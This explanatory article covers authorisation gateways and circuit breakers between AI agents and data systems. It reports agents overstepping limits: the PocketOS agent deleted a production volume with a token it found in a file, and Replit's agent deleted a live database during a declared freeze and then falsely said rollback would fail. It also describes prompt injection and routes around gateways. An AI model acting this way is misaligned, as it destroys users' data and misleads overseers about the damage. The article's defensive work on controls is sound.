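# Authorisation gateways and circuit breakers between AI agents and data systems

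## Why a valid credential is not enough

An authorisation gateway is software that sits between an AI agent and the systems whose data the agent can change, such as databases and payment services. It examines each change before it takes effect, then allows it, refuses it, or holds it until a person decides. A circuit breaker cuts the agent off when its activity becomes abnormal. Both are needed because most data systems carry out nearly any request that arrives with a valid password or key, whoever or whatever sent it.

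### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. The agent was Cursor, a programming assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, a cloud hosting company. Railway's account, written by an employee, Abdelwahab, appeared four days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token in a file on the user's machine and used it to send a volumeDelete command to Railway's API, the interface that programs use instead of the web dashboard. The token was valid, so the API ran the deletion, as it would have for any release script.

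The token had account-wide scope, the broadest that Railway issues. According to Railway's *Public API* documentation, such a token can do anything its owner may do, in every project the owner can reach. Railway also offered narrower tokens, including one limited to a single environment, which is a separate copy of the software such as production (the copy customers use) or staging (a test copy). Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token page did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

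PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, is harsher and calls every Railway token "effectively root", meaning unlimited. He is wrong about environments, since a token for staging alone should have failed against a production volume. But he has a point about operations, because the tokens users create on the dashboard differ in where they work, and the documentation describes no way to restrict them to one kind of action. As far as the documentation shows, a token for managing web addresses in production could still have deleted production's volumes.

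Deletion through the API was also immediate and permanent, whereas a person who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Railway staff knew about this difference, which an employee explains in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread in the company's support forum about a volume that another customer lost on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost its own. Ordinary backups offered no protection either, because wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, as Railway's database documentation warns.

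Early reports of permanent loss were wrong. Crane's post of 25 April, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes falling back on a three-month-old backup and rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails, while rental firms faced customers they had no record of. But Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups" for hardware failures, and these had survived. In *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Leib (2026) quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the restoration took 30 minutes once the two were in touch. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. The data was restored about two days after the deletion, so PocketOS's customers had already worked through a Saturday without it.

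Railway has since given API deletions the same 48-hour delay and has delayed the deletion of backups too. Abdelwahab says this issue can't happen again, which is fair if "this issue" means this command, but a valid login can still destroy data in other ways. A Railway customer, docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, later asked for the same rescue after a command inside the database had erased its contents. According to the answer pinned to the thread, Railway could not help because the volume was intact and the database had run a valid instruction from its user. The 48-hour delay also seems not to cover wiping a volume, as opposed to deleting it, judging by the reply to muckenhammer-create (2026) in *Production Data Loss*.

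Railway confirms the token, its scope and the call. Crane is the only source for some of the best-known details: that the agent was on a routine staging task, that it ran into a credential mismatch, that Crane had made the token only to add and remove web domains, and that the deletion took nine seconds. The evidence for the agent's reasons is even weaker. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect staging only, and listed the rules it had broken. Newspapers called this a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that language models generate such text from patterns in their training data and from the conversation in front of them. An explanation written on request after the event is therefore poor evidence of what led to the call.

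People also disagreed about whether Crane had given the agent access. Cooper said a customer's AI had been "granted" a token with full permissions. Information Age reports that when critics made the same charge, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." The distinction hardly matters for designing controls, because an agent that can read a file can use the key inside it.

### The code freeze at Replit

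PocketOS had also given its agent written safety rules, which by Crane's account forbade this sort of action. An earlier case shows more clearly that an agent can break such rules. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out the coding agent of Replit, a platform where users build software by describing it in ordinary language. Beatrice Nolan reported in Fortune that Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning no changes to the live system. The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

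The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* adds that the agent had been told repeatedly not to change anything, though it qualifies this, like most of the story, with "reportedly". The sequence of warnings comes from Lemkin's own posts. The deletion is better supported, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged it and called it "unacceptable".

When a user declares a freeze in a chat, the agent's program passes that text to the language model with the rest of the conversation. The text makes some actions less likely, but the database receives only a command and a login, and the login works as well during a freeze as before it. Masad's remedies show where the weakness lay. Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback, and started on a mode in which the agent can only plan. With the databases separated, an agent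 working in development should have no route to the live data, whether or not the model follows instructions. Crane reached the same view of his own case, writing that rules in a prompt are advisory and that enforcement belongs in the token system, the API gateway and the code that handles destructive commands.

The Replit agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. An agent's report of the damage it has done therefore deserves no more trust than its promise to avoid damage.

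Better models may not make these controls unnecessary. Crane stressed that he was running the most capable and most expensive model on offer. Three months later, Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (roughly, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reported that Claude Opus 5, a newer model, had mistaken a live environment for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. These incidents show that the mistake recurred with a newer model, but they are too few to show how often it happens or whether the rate is falling.

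### Agents, writes and credentials

An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. The model only produces text. When that text names a tool and its inputs, the surrounding program runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next step. Each use of a tool is a tool call. At PocketOS, the tool was the command line, and the destructive call was one short command that sent a web request.

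Many tool calls only read data. A write is any action that changes data or has an effect outside the agent, such as an update, a deletion, a payment or a sent message. To make a write, the agent usually needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that a system uses to recognise the caller. Railway's credential was a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it.

Authentication establishes who is sending a request, and authorisation determines whether a recognised caller may do this particular thing now. Abdelwahab sums up how Railway's API had always worked: "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs" (a mutation is a request that changes something). There was a limited form of authorisation, since the account's owner had the right to delete the account's volumes and the token carried that right. But nobody had built a check on whether a repair in staging gave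 any reason to delete a volume in production, and the API could not have performed one because the request held no information about the task.

Tighter credentials reduce what a stray token can reach. Railway's later guide for agents advises them to choose the narrowest token that does the job, and the access tokens that users grant to outside applications through the browser expire after an hour. But until a token expires, every write within its scope still goes through.

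### Why rights made for people fit agents badly

Companies have long granted broad rights, mostly without serious consequences. An employee who is allowed to delete a volume normally knows what is on it, has a reason to delete it, and has to confirm the deletion in a dashboard. Release scripts skip the confirmation, but a programmer wrote each one in advance and it does the same thing on every run. An agent uses the same interfaces as scripts, also without confirmation, but decides its steps as it goes. It lacks both the employee's knowledge and the script's predictability, which made broad rights tolerable.

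Abdelwahab, writing from the hosting company's side, says that agents move faster and take more turns than people do. What an agent does is also less closely tied to what the user asked for, because the agent works from an interpretation of the task that can drift. And an agent tends to keep going after a mistake, where a person who noticed it would stop and ask for help, and sometimes makes things worse while trying to repair the first error.

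These are one company's impressions, without figures, and Railway has some interest in blaming its customers' agents. People wipe production data too, and neither of the customers who later asked for help recovering data on Railway's forum mentioned an agent. Speed is the easiest difference to see between agents and people. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers an alleged deletion by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which works out at about 466 files a second. At that rate, a person who needed ten seconds to notice and stop the agent would lose more than 4,600 files.

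### What a write meets on its way

A gateway adds the missing check, whether this write belongs to this task, in a component outside the agent. It only works if the write reaches the gateway before it reaches the data system. The PocketOS agent sent its request straight to Railway with a token from a file, so a gateway on some other route would have made no difference.

The gateway then looks up the task risk level, a grade given to the agent's current task that determines which writes may proceed without review. Next, it estimates the damage the write could do, based on how many records it touches, how much money it moves, and whether anyone could reverse it. A delay on deletions, like Railway's, lowers the estimate. The gateway then uses the grade and the estimate to apply its policy, the machine-readable rules under which it allows, refuses or holds a write. A gateway fails closed if it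 refuses writes when it can't reach a decision, for instance because it has lost contact with the service that stores the policy.

Holding a write means suspending it until a named reviewer approves or rejects it. The named reviewer is a person identified in advance who has the authority to decide and is accountable for the decision.

Writes that look harmless individually can still cause harm together, so the gateway also applies caps and budgets. A cap is a fixed limit on the size of one write or on the number of writes in a period. A budget is an allowance for total possible loss. Each write reduces it, and the gateway refuses further writes when none is left. The last control is the circuit breaker, which cuts off an agent's writes when the agent's activity is abnormal, whatever credentials the agent holds. Sometimes the abnormal activity is harmless, as on a sale day, and cutting it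 off is called a false trip.

### One damaged order

In a hypothetical online shop, an AI support agent can update the order database and send refunds through a payment provider. A customer writes that a $60 lamp arrived broken, and the agent's task is to refund that one order. The agent could respond with any of five actions. Its credentials are valid for all of them, so without a gateway the database and the payment provider would carry out whichever it requested.

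- The agent changes the status of the order to "damaged". This touches one row, and anyone on the staff can change it back. The damage estimate is close to nothing and the decision step should allow it without troubling a person.
- The agent refunds $60. Money leaves the shop, so the write matters more than a status change, but the amount matches the order and the task. The decision step should allow this as well, and the refund should draw down the budget.
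- The agent refunds $900. A stricter shop might refuse anything above the price of the order. This one sometimes compensates customers for further losses, so the decision step should hold the refund for a named reviewer, who can look at the complaint and see whether anything justifies the sum.
- The agent means to update one order but leaves out the condition that says which, and the command would change all 48,000 rows in the table. The damage estimate should catch this by counting the rows before the command runs, and the decision step should refuse it. A limit on the number of requests would miss it, because it is a single request. PocketOS was in the same position: Railway allows customers on its Pro plan 10,000 requests an hour, and the agent needed one.
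- The agent sends 400 refunds of $20 in ten minutes. It may be stuck in a loop, or it may have fallen to prompt injection: instructions planted in content the agent reads, here perhaps a customer's message, which it then follows as if they came from its user. A policy that ties refunds to the one order in the task should refuse most of these. If the policy looks only at the amount, each refund passes, being smaller than the $60 that was fine a moment ago. Caps and the budget should then stop the run well short of its $8,000 total. The circuit breaker should cut the agent off as well, since a refund every second and a half is nothing like normal support work.

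## Placing a gateway in the path of every write

Suppose the online shop puts a gateway between its support agent and the payment provider, and the agent tries to refund $60 for the broken lamp. The model writes a tool call that names the refund tool, the order and the amount. Before any money moves, the program around the model passes the call to the gateway, the only refund tool the shop has connected.

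The gateway then identifies the user behind the call. It can't rely on the call itself for this, because the model wrote the call and a planted instruction may have influenced it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that requires users to sign every message with a secret key. The gateway verifies the signature, marks that user as active, and accepts a tool call only if it carries the identifier of the user's latest verified message. A customer may pose as the shop's owner in an email, but without the owner's signature the email gives the agent no extra rights. Signatures don't help when planted text leads the agent to request something the active user is allowed to do, so the gateway also needs rules on amounts and recipients. It also needs a trustworthy source for the task, which in the shop could be the ticket system that records the order number.

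Next, the gateway turns the request into a typed operation, a record in which each field has a fixed type. Here the action is a refund, the object is one order, the amount is 60 US dollars and the recipient is the card used for the payment. A rule can compare each field with the ticket, which would be hard to do with a free-text request to give the customer their money back.

The gateway now gets a decision on whether the operation may proceed. If it may, the gateway adds the payment provider's key from its own store and forwards the request. The agent receives the result but never the key. If PocketOS had kept its Railway token in such a store, the agent would not have found a usable token in the file.

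### Complete mediation, and who decides

These controls depend on every write passing through the gateway. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists eight design principles for protecting data. One, complete mediation, requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorised. Another, fail-safe defaults, requires the system to refuse access unless a rule permits it.

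*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) adapts complete mediation to agents by letting the model reach tools and untrusted sources only through a monitor, which decides one request at a time. If an agent issues several tool calls at once, the program running it has to submit them to the monitor one after another. Otherwise the monitor could approve two $60 refunds for the same lamp, because it would check each against a record that didn't yet include the other.

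Security engineers usually split the gateway's work between two components. The policy decision point applies the rules to decide whether to allow a write, and the policy enforcement point sits in the write's path and can block it. In *Mandato* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions against signed mandates, the enforcement point is deliberately minimal, while the decision point consults the mandates, the record of revoked mandates and the usage counters. Amazon Web Services describes the same split in its customer guidance, *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*. Its gateway enforces decisions, and a separate engine evaluates rules written in Cedar, a language for authorisation policies. An action is allowed only if a rule permits it and no rule forbids it.

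This split lets a company change its rules without changing the software that carries its traffic, but something still has to enforce each decision. By default, Kodathala's gateway returns a decision and leaves the agent's own program to carry out or drop the call. In an optional mode, the gateway forwards the call itself and releases the credential only after approval. This is safer because a program that ignored the decision would not have the credential it needed to act.

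Other systems keep the credential from the agent in different ways. The *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) creates a credential once it has accepted the action. Mandato's tool servers accept connections only from the gateway's machine identity, so they should refuse an agent that connects directly, whatever passwords it has found.

### Four places for the check

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews six places where an enforcement point could go. It finds that, across all six, moving a check away from the model and closer to the data gives it more power to stop a write but less information about the task. Four of the places matter most for databases.

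| Where the check runs | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own framework | The conversation, the plan and each proposed tool call | Anything the agent does outside the framework |
| A proxy for the agent's tools | The tool's name and inputs, the caller, and the task if another system supplies it | What the tool does once it runs, and calls by other routes |
| A proxy for the database | The text of each database command and the login behind it | The reason for the command, and all payments and messages |
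| The database's own permissions | Every command by every route, with the tables and rows it touches | The task, and often the person behind the agent's login |

A framework is the software that runs the agent's loop of model and tools. Most frameworks have controls for pausing or cancelling a run, and *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these in six open-source frameworks. The stop controls in all six fell short of what their names and documentation implied, and some writes still took effect after an operator had reason to think the run was stopped. Khan then built a gate outside the frameworks, which blocked every violation the tests had found, provided that all writes went through it.

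Many tool proxies use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for agents to discover and call tools. A company can insert such a proxy by changing the address the agent connects to, without otherwise changing the agent or the tools. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) argues for this placement by analogy with databases, which enforce row-level limits themselves instead of relying on each application to enforce them.

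How much a tool proxy can check depends on the tools. If the shop's agent has a tool that sets the status of one order and requires an order number, a single call can't make the mistake that would have changed 48,000 rows. If the agent has a tool that runs any database command, the proxy receives the command as text and must work out what it would do. A database proxy is better suited to working that out, and *FactGate* (2026) puts one in front of PostgreSQL, a widely used database.

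The database's own permissions would let the 48,000-row update through, because the agent's login is allowed to update orders. They are still worth setting because they apply to every route to the database. *SQL Query Engine* (2026) describes a system that answers questions in ordinary language by having a model write database commands. The system opens its connection in read-only mode, so the database rejects any insertion, update or deletion the model writes. An agent that has to write data can't use a read-only connection, but it can have a login without the right to delete tables.

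Surapani and colleagues recommend checks at several levels. For the shop, a sensible minimum would be a tool proxy that has the ticket and a database login with few rights.

### Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement

Whoever builds an agent wants it to get its work done, and may write permissive rules for it. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) therefore give the data's owner final authority over what the agent may do. Their design, Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement, puts a proxy between the agent's tools and the systems behind them. The proxy combines the owner's policy, which sets the maximum permissions, with the agent's policy, which can reduce those permissions for one agent but can't extend them.

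Every call is denied by default, and only an owner's rule can make it eligible. Either policy can then tighten the result, and the strictest result applies. From least to most strict, the results are permit, defer (hold for an outside decision) and deny. Other restrictions combine the same way. The smaller of two caps applies, a record must pass both policies' filters, and a field stays visible only if both policies allow it. The proxy therefore reaches the same result whatever order it reads the rules in.

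Let *T*(S) be the set of exchanges that the owner's policy S would allow alone, *T*(S, A) the set allowed once the agent's policy A is added, and *T*(C) the set that the credential C could carry out. Millstone and colleagues prove that

*T*(S, A) ⊆ *T*(S),

and that, if every call goes through the proxy, whatever runs lies within both *T*(S, A) and *T*(C). In the shop, the finance team might permit refunds up to the price of the order and hold larger ones. If the agent's builder added a rule to hold everything above $50, the $60 refund would wait. If the builder wrote a rule permitting $900, the $900 refund would stay on hold, because an agent's rule can't create permission. The proof offers no protection against a finance team that sets the ceiling too high.

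The authors work at Redpanda Data, which has a production version, but they tested a simplified public release against mock-ups of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work and service requests. They ran 3,621 trials across 71 tasks, four models and several configurations. In the main comparison, they tested agents with and without the proxy, and the prompts contained six data-handling rules in both cases. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, if an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or if a forbidden change took effect. The proxy cut the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%. With each family of similar tasks weighted equally, the reduction was 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

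Most of these failures involved reading. Forbidden changes took effect in 8.1% of trials with no rules, in 5.5% with the rules in the prompt, and in none with the proxy added. The headline figure therefore overstates the proxy's benefit for writes, although about two-thirds as many forbidden changes still took effect with the prompt alone as with no rules. A second language model that reviewed the agent's replies did no better than the prompt, because it received each reply only after the tools had run. The failure rate with this reviewer was 58.6% on the one agent model tested that way.

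The proxy also lowered the share of tasks completed, from 79.1% to 60.9%. Some of this drop was intended, since 12 of the 71 tasks asked for something the policy should refuse or hold, but the scoring still required the requested action for completion. But agents also finished only 71.7% of the 54 tasks in which the proxy was meant to narrow a request or trim a response. Only five tasks should have passed through unchanged, too few to show how often the proxy would interfere with ordinary work. The release could hold a write but couldn't forward it after approval, so forwarding approved writes is untested. The proxy makes no extra call to a language model, but Millstone and colleagues did not measure the delay it adds.

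### AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) separates the authorisation decision from its enforcement with a token that works for one narrow purpose. The agent proposes a tool call and declares what it is for. A policy engine checks the proposal and, if it passes, issues a signed token that names the agent, the session, the action and the resource. The agent sends the token with its call to a gateway, which verifies the signature, checks that the token matches the call and has not been revoked, and then forwards the call to the tool.

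In the sample policy for a bank, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and works once. The agent holds this token itself, whereas in the shop's system the gateway holds the credential. Even so, an agent that kept a payment token could do far less with it than the PocketOS agent did with the Railway token.

The engine issues a token only if seven conditions hold. Among other things, the agent must have completed any required earlier steps, such as looking up the balance before a payment, and must not already hold a permission that the policy forbids in combination with the new one. The declared purpose must also be on the policy's list, but this is weak evidence because the model supplies the purpose. The check on where inputs came from gives stronger protection. For a payment, the recipient must appear in the user's request or another source the policy trusts. If the recipient appears only in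 a document the agent has retrieved, the engine refuses the token.

Each agent also has a trust score, which starts at 0.8. Each refusal or other anomaly multiplies the score by 0.7, so three in a row reduce it to 0.27 and cut the agent off. Recovery is slow because each normal action closes only 1% of the remaining gap to 1. The sample payment rule requires a score of at least 0.8, so with the default settings, one mistaken refusal would block payments until the agent had completed 79 normal actions.

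Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two sets of prompt injection attacks, with GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4. On AgentDojo, which has 949 attacked tasks in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office work, AgentCap reduced the share of successful attacks from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. On the 1,054 attacks of InjecAgent, the share fell from 23.2% to 8.6% with GPT-4o and from 12.0% to zero with GPT-5.4. AgentCap also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed when they were not under attack, by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. Some of the attacks that still succeeded only sought a misleading reply, which no check on tools can stop, and the rest exploited gaps in the policy.

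These are good results, but each condition ran only once, so we don't know how much they vary by chance. The authors also based the policies on the benchmarks' own descriptions of tools and tasks, though they wrote no rules aimed at particular attacks. A company that can't list its agent's tasks in advance would probably see more gaps or more refusals.

The checks themselves take very little time. Issuing a token took a median of 0.067 milliseconds, and verifying one took 0.080. Kodathala measured at most 0.03 milliseconds for a decision, and Khan measured about one millisecond per write. A gateway on another machine adds a network trip, but this would add little to the running time of an agent that waits for a language model before every step.

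### Routes around the gateway

Both designs assume that the agent has no other way to reach the data, but it often does. Kodathala tested two agent programs with their built-in shell, file and web tools left on alongside the gateway. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never consulted the gateway. The remedies are to disable the overlapping tools, restrict the machine's outgoing connections, and keep secrets off the machine. Removing the secrets seems the most dependable, because it still works when someone has overlooked a route.

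It is easy to overlook a path around the gateway. *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds the check into an operating system, first claimed that all 123 paths from agent to system went through it. A later count found 59 paths, 43 of which went through the check, and the author withdrew the claim. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) offers no guarantee for any path left outside its gate. It lists the kinds of path to cover, including files, shell commands, network requests, code repositories and other agents, along with tests to confirm that attempts to bypass the gate fail.

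An alternative is to isolate the agent and inspect everything that enters or leaves. *Kairos* (2026) does this on the host machine, so its coverage does not depend on which tool the agent uses. But the purpose of a write is harder to determine at that level, and a monitor that can only allow or refuse will block some legitimate work or let some attacks through.

### Requests that hide their effect

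The gateway approves a write based on the tool's description, so it can let through a write that does something the description doesn't mention. The description may leave out a side effect, such as an email that goes to the customer whenever an order changes status, or a programmer may have changed the tool since the description was written. Surapani and colleagues add that a tool's supplier can describe it dishonestly.

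They recommend basing the list of tools on what the code does, tying each approval to a particular version, and repeating the review when the version changes. Millstone and colleagues require the proxy to deny any operation that it can't translate into typed form, unless another control covers it. Their tests show that a query can still be mishandled after it leaves the proxy. In 116 trials the mock data system mishandled a query that the proxy had narrowed, and in 65 of those it applied a broader filter than the proxy had sent. Leaving out all 116 trials barely changed the overall result, but a gateway's restrictions take effect only if the system behind it carries out the request as written.

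Some products check a call only after the tool has run. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) distinguishes denial before an action, which prevents it, from denial afterwards, which only withholds the result from the agent. Denial afterwards is too late to stop a deletion or a payment. AWS's gateway also has a log-only mode that records the decisions it would have made. This is a sensible way to try out a policy on live traffic, but the gateway doesn't block any calls until someone switches it to enforcement.

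### When the gateway is down

Placing a gateway in the path of every write also adds a point of failure. A gateway that is available 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. During those hours, the system can either refuse writes (fail closed) or let them through unchecked (fail open).

Most of the designs fail closed, meaning they block an action when they can't complete a check. In *Faramesh* (2026), a crash, a timeout or a lost connection in the deciding service never counts as permission. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also refuses an action if the gateway can't record its decision. The Sovereign Execution Broker refuses when it can't confirm that an approval is still valid, since an attacker could otherwise keep using a revoked approval by blocking the revocation notice.

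*Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares failing open with failing closed under simulated attacks. Under attacks that used forged records, 18.4% got past a system that failed open and 1.3% past one that failed closed, which lost 8.2% of its availability. Failing closed seems worthwhile in that case. Under attacks that left records out, 7.7% got through either way, and failing closed reduced availability by 11.5% without blocking any more of them. Failing closed only helps when the system can detect that something is missing. Results may differ for ordinary breakdowns.

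Failing closed also lets outsiders cause an outage. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) concedes that anyone who can keep its checking service unreachable can halt every agent that depends on it, and recommends a second connection and a standby in another location.

For most writes, an outage is still less harmful than letting writes through unchecked. A customer can wait until the afternoon for a $60 refund, and staff can issue urgent ones through their own logins, but a deleted database may be gone for good. An outage can do more harm when the write itself prevents harm, such as blocking a stolen card. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots, refuses ordinary actions when its check fails but still allows a short list of emergency actions approved in advance, such as stopping or calling for help. A company could draw up a similar list for its data systems, as long as every write on it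 is narrow and easy to reverse.

If the gateway refuses a refund in the middle of a task and the agent doesn't find out, the agent may tell the customer that the money is on its way. Kairos therefore reports every refusal of a held action to the agent, and a gateway that fails closed should also report the writes it refuses during an outage.

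## Setting the risk level of a task

Even a gateway in the path of every write needs information about the agent's task. Issuing 400 refunds of $20 would be a serious error if the shop's agent were handling one broken lamp, but correct if the shop had recalled a faulty lamp and promised every buyer $20 back. The payment provider would receive identical requests in both cases.

Similarly, deleting a volume is a normal last step when an engineer asks an agent to clear away an old test environment, but not during a routine staging task like the one at PocketOS that Crane described.

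Fewer writes may proceed without review when the task risk level is higher. The level covers the whole task, so the gateway still has to judge each write separately, including whether it can be reversed.

The gateway must identify a task before it can grade its risk. The shop's gateway can identify the task from the ticket. When a user makes a request in free text, a model can classify it. A purpose declared by the agent, as in AgentCap, is not a reliable substitute, because a planted instruction may have influenced it.

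### From roles to measured risk

Companies mostly grant access by role. Everyone in customer support gets the same permissions and keeps them whatever they are working on. In *Task-based Authorization Controls* (1997), Thomas and Sandhu proposed instead that a system activate a permission when a step of the work calls for it and deactivate it afterwards. A clerk could then issue a refund only while settling a claim.

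In a 2004 report, JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed that access decisions should explicitly weigh how much risk is acceptable. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) traces its design to that report. According to the paper, later researchers concentrated on estimating the risk of single accesses, and few built anything that organisations adopted.

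They suggest that ordinary roles worked well enough for human staff because most employees act in good faith, audits and penalties deter many of the others, and a person can do only so much in an hour. This is a plausible guess. None of these conditions holds for an agent that has started following planted instructions, since it works at machine speed and the threat of dismissal doesn't deter it.

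### How RATION sets limits

Du and colleagues built RATION at Perplexity, an AI search company, with Purdue and Rutgers universities. It sets limits for each task based on what the user asked for and what similar tasks have needed before.

In advance, a language model sorts past requests into a few categories by purpose. For simulated customer service, these included general inquiries, subscription changes, and "order remediation", which covers returns, exchanges and refunds. The broken lamp would presumably fall under order remediation. A model also labels each tool by whether it reads data, changes data or deals with an outside party. RATION counts the last two as writes.

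For each category, RATION then lists as allowed every tool used in past harmless runs. It also sets thresholds for the total number of tool calls, the number of writes, and the number of tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), each at the 95th percentile of those runs. With 100 past runs, it would rank them by number of writes, from lowest to highest, and use the figure for the 95th. With fewer than 20 runs, it uses the highest figure, so a single unusual run can set the threshold.

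When a request arrives, a model assigns it to a category and then extracts any limits the user stated. If the user asks for a report to be sent to one address in at most two messages, that address becomes the only permitted recipient and two becomes the maximum number of messages. A user can also limit the size of each action, for example to $200 per transfer.

From then on, a deterministic monitor, an ordinary program with no language model, checks every call before it runs. It refuses a call that breaks one of the user's limits or uses a tool outside the list. If a call would only exceed a threshold, the monitor returns it to the agent with an instruction to reread the user's request. The agent can propose the call again if it still considers the call necessary. This is weaker than a hold because no person takes part.

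### What RATION stopped, and what it cost

Du and colleagues tested RATION against prompt injection on four benchmarks. DTap covers 14 fields of work and uses attacks written by an automated attacker. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks in which the agent must change its plans as it goes. Agent Security Bench (ASB) covers ten occupations. The fourth benchmark was AgentDojo, which AgentCap also used.

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded, without and with RATION | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
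|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

The largest drop in task completion with RATION when there was no attack was five percentage points, on AgentDyn, which is well within the margin of error of about 12 points. Under attack, agents completed more tasks with RATION than without it, presumably because an agent that drops a planted instruction can continue its assigned task. A cruder defence, which picks a fixed set of tools before the agent starts, did better against DTap's attacks, letting 11.2% succeed, but agents using it completed only 27.3% of their tasks under attack.

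The DTap result is the most informative of the four. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, an old model, for the other benchmarks because the newer GPT-5.4 already resisted almost every attack on AgentDyn and AgentDojo without help. Even GPT-5.4 was vulnerable on DTap, and RATION still let through about one attack in six.

Its success there varied widely by type of work. In customer service, the attack success rate fell from 40.6% to 4.0%. In coding it fell only from 69.7% to 35.3%, and in medical tasks from 48.5% to 39.4%. Du and colleagues note that a tool that accepts free-form commands gives their rules little to check. This may explain the coding result, and the same problem would arise with an agent that writes its own database commands.

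They also added the controls one at a time, and the results weaken the case for measured risk. On DTap's telecom tasks, the user's stated limits on individual calls cut attack success from 42.3% to 17.2%. Adding stated limits on totals reduced it to 14.7%, and adding the list of allowed tools reduced it to 6.4%. The thresholds from past runs then made no further difference. On AgentDyn, those thresholds reduced attack success from 5.9% to 1.4%, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 63.6% to 57.3%. Sorting requests into categories also made little difference. Attack success on the telecom tasks was 6.4% with categories and 7.5% with a single set of thresholds and tools for all telecom work.

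The most novel part of the design therefore contributed least against prompt injection. The thresholds may be more useful when an agent goes wrong without an attacker. Du and colleagues ran 12 web tasks in which the requested page was missing. The undefended agent did something unsafe in ten of them, mostly by probing parts of the site that nobody had asked it to visit. With RATION, it did nothing unsafe in any of the 12. They credit the running totals, though they did not test each control separately on these tasks. By Crane's account, the PocketOS agent also went wrong after hitting an obstacle, so this kind of failure deserves a larger test.

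RATION's limits also came from unusually good records. The researchers ran each benchmark's own requests without attacks, then set limits for one fifth of the requests using runs of the other four fifths. A company deploying its first agent has no such history. When the researchers used invented requests instead, attack success barely changed, but the share of ASB tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 80.0% to 48.3%. Someone also has to check that the past runs were harmless, because an unnoticed attack in the logs could raise the limits for all later requests.

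### Where the limits give way

RATION gives an agent the most freedom when a request fits none of its categories. It puts the request in a fallback category, which allows every tool and uses the highest threshold from any other category. The user's stated limits still apply, but a vague request may not include any.

A malfunction in the sorting model has a worse effect. If the model twice fails to return a usable category, RATION falls back to the loosest thresholds and skips the user's stated limits, even though those limits stopped most of the attacks in the tests. This keeps tasks moving in an experiment, but if a gateway in front of a payment provider can't classify a task, it should apply the strictest level and hold every write until someone has classified the task.

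The thresholds also loosen under pressure. Each time the monitor interrupts the agent, it raises the threshold concerned by half, so that it doesn't keep interrupting at the same level of activity. Suppose past runs give a limit of 8 writes. The monitor sends the ninth back and raises the limit to 12. If the agent persists, the limit becomes 18 and then 27. After *n* interruptions it stands at

8 × 1.5ⁿ.

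Ten interruptions bring it to about 461, so a persistent agent could send all 400 refunds if no other rule stopped it. The rule only works if interrupting the agent is enough to bring it back to its task. That seems to have happened often on AgentDyn, but it leaves the decision with the agent, whose judgement is in doubt.

Du and colleagues present RATION as a proof of concept and expect a system with users present to ask those users what to do. The shop could leave the limit at 8 and hold the ninth write for a named reviewer. At the 95th percentile, however, up to one harmless task in 20 would cross any given threshold, and a reviewer would have to check each one. Du and colleagues mention the 99th percentile as an option for a company that wants fewer interruptions.

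The researchers also let an attacker study RATION and refine its messages in up to 200 attempts per task. On the telecom tasks, attack success rose from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. Every success came from altering a tool's description, which RATION treats as trustworthy. When the researchers restored the descriptions from a trusted copy before each run, attack success fell to 1.2%, even after the attacker had adapted again.

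### ToolFence and the source of each value

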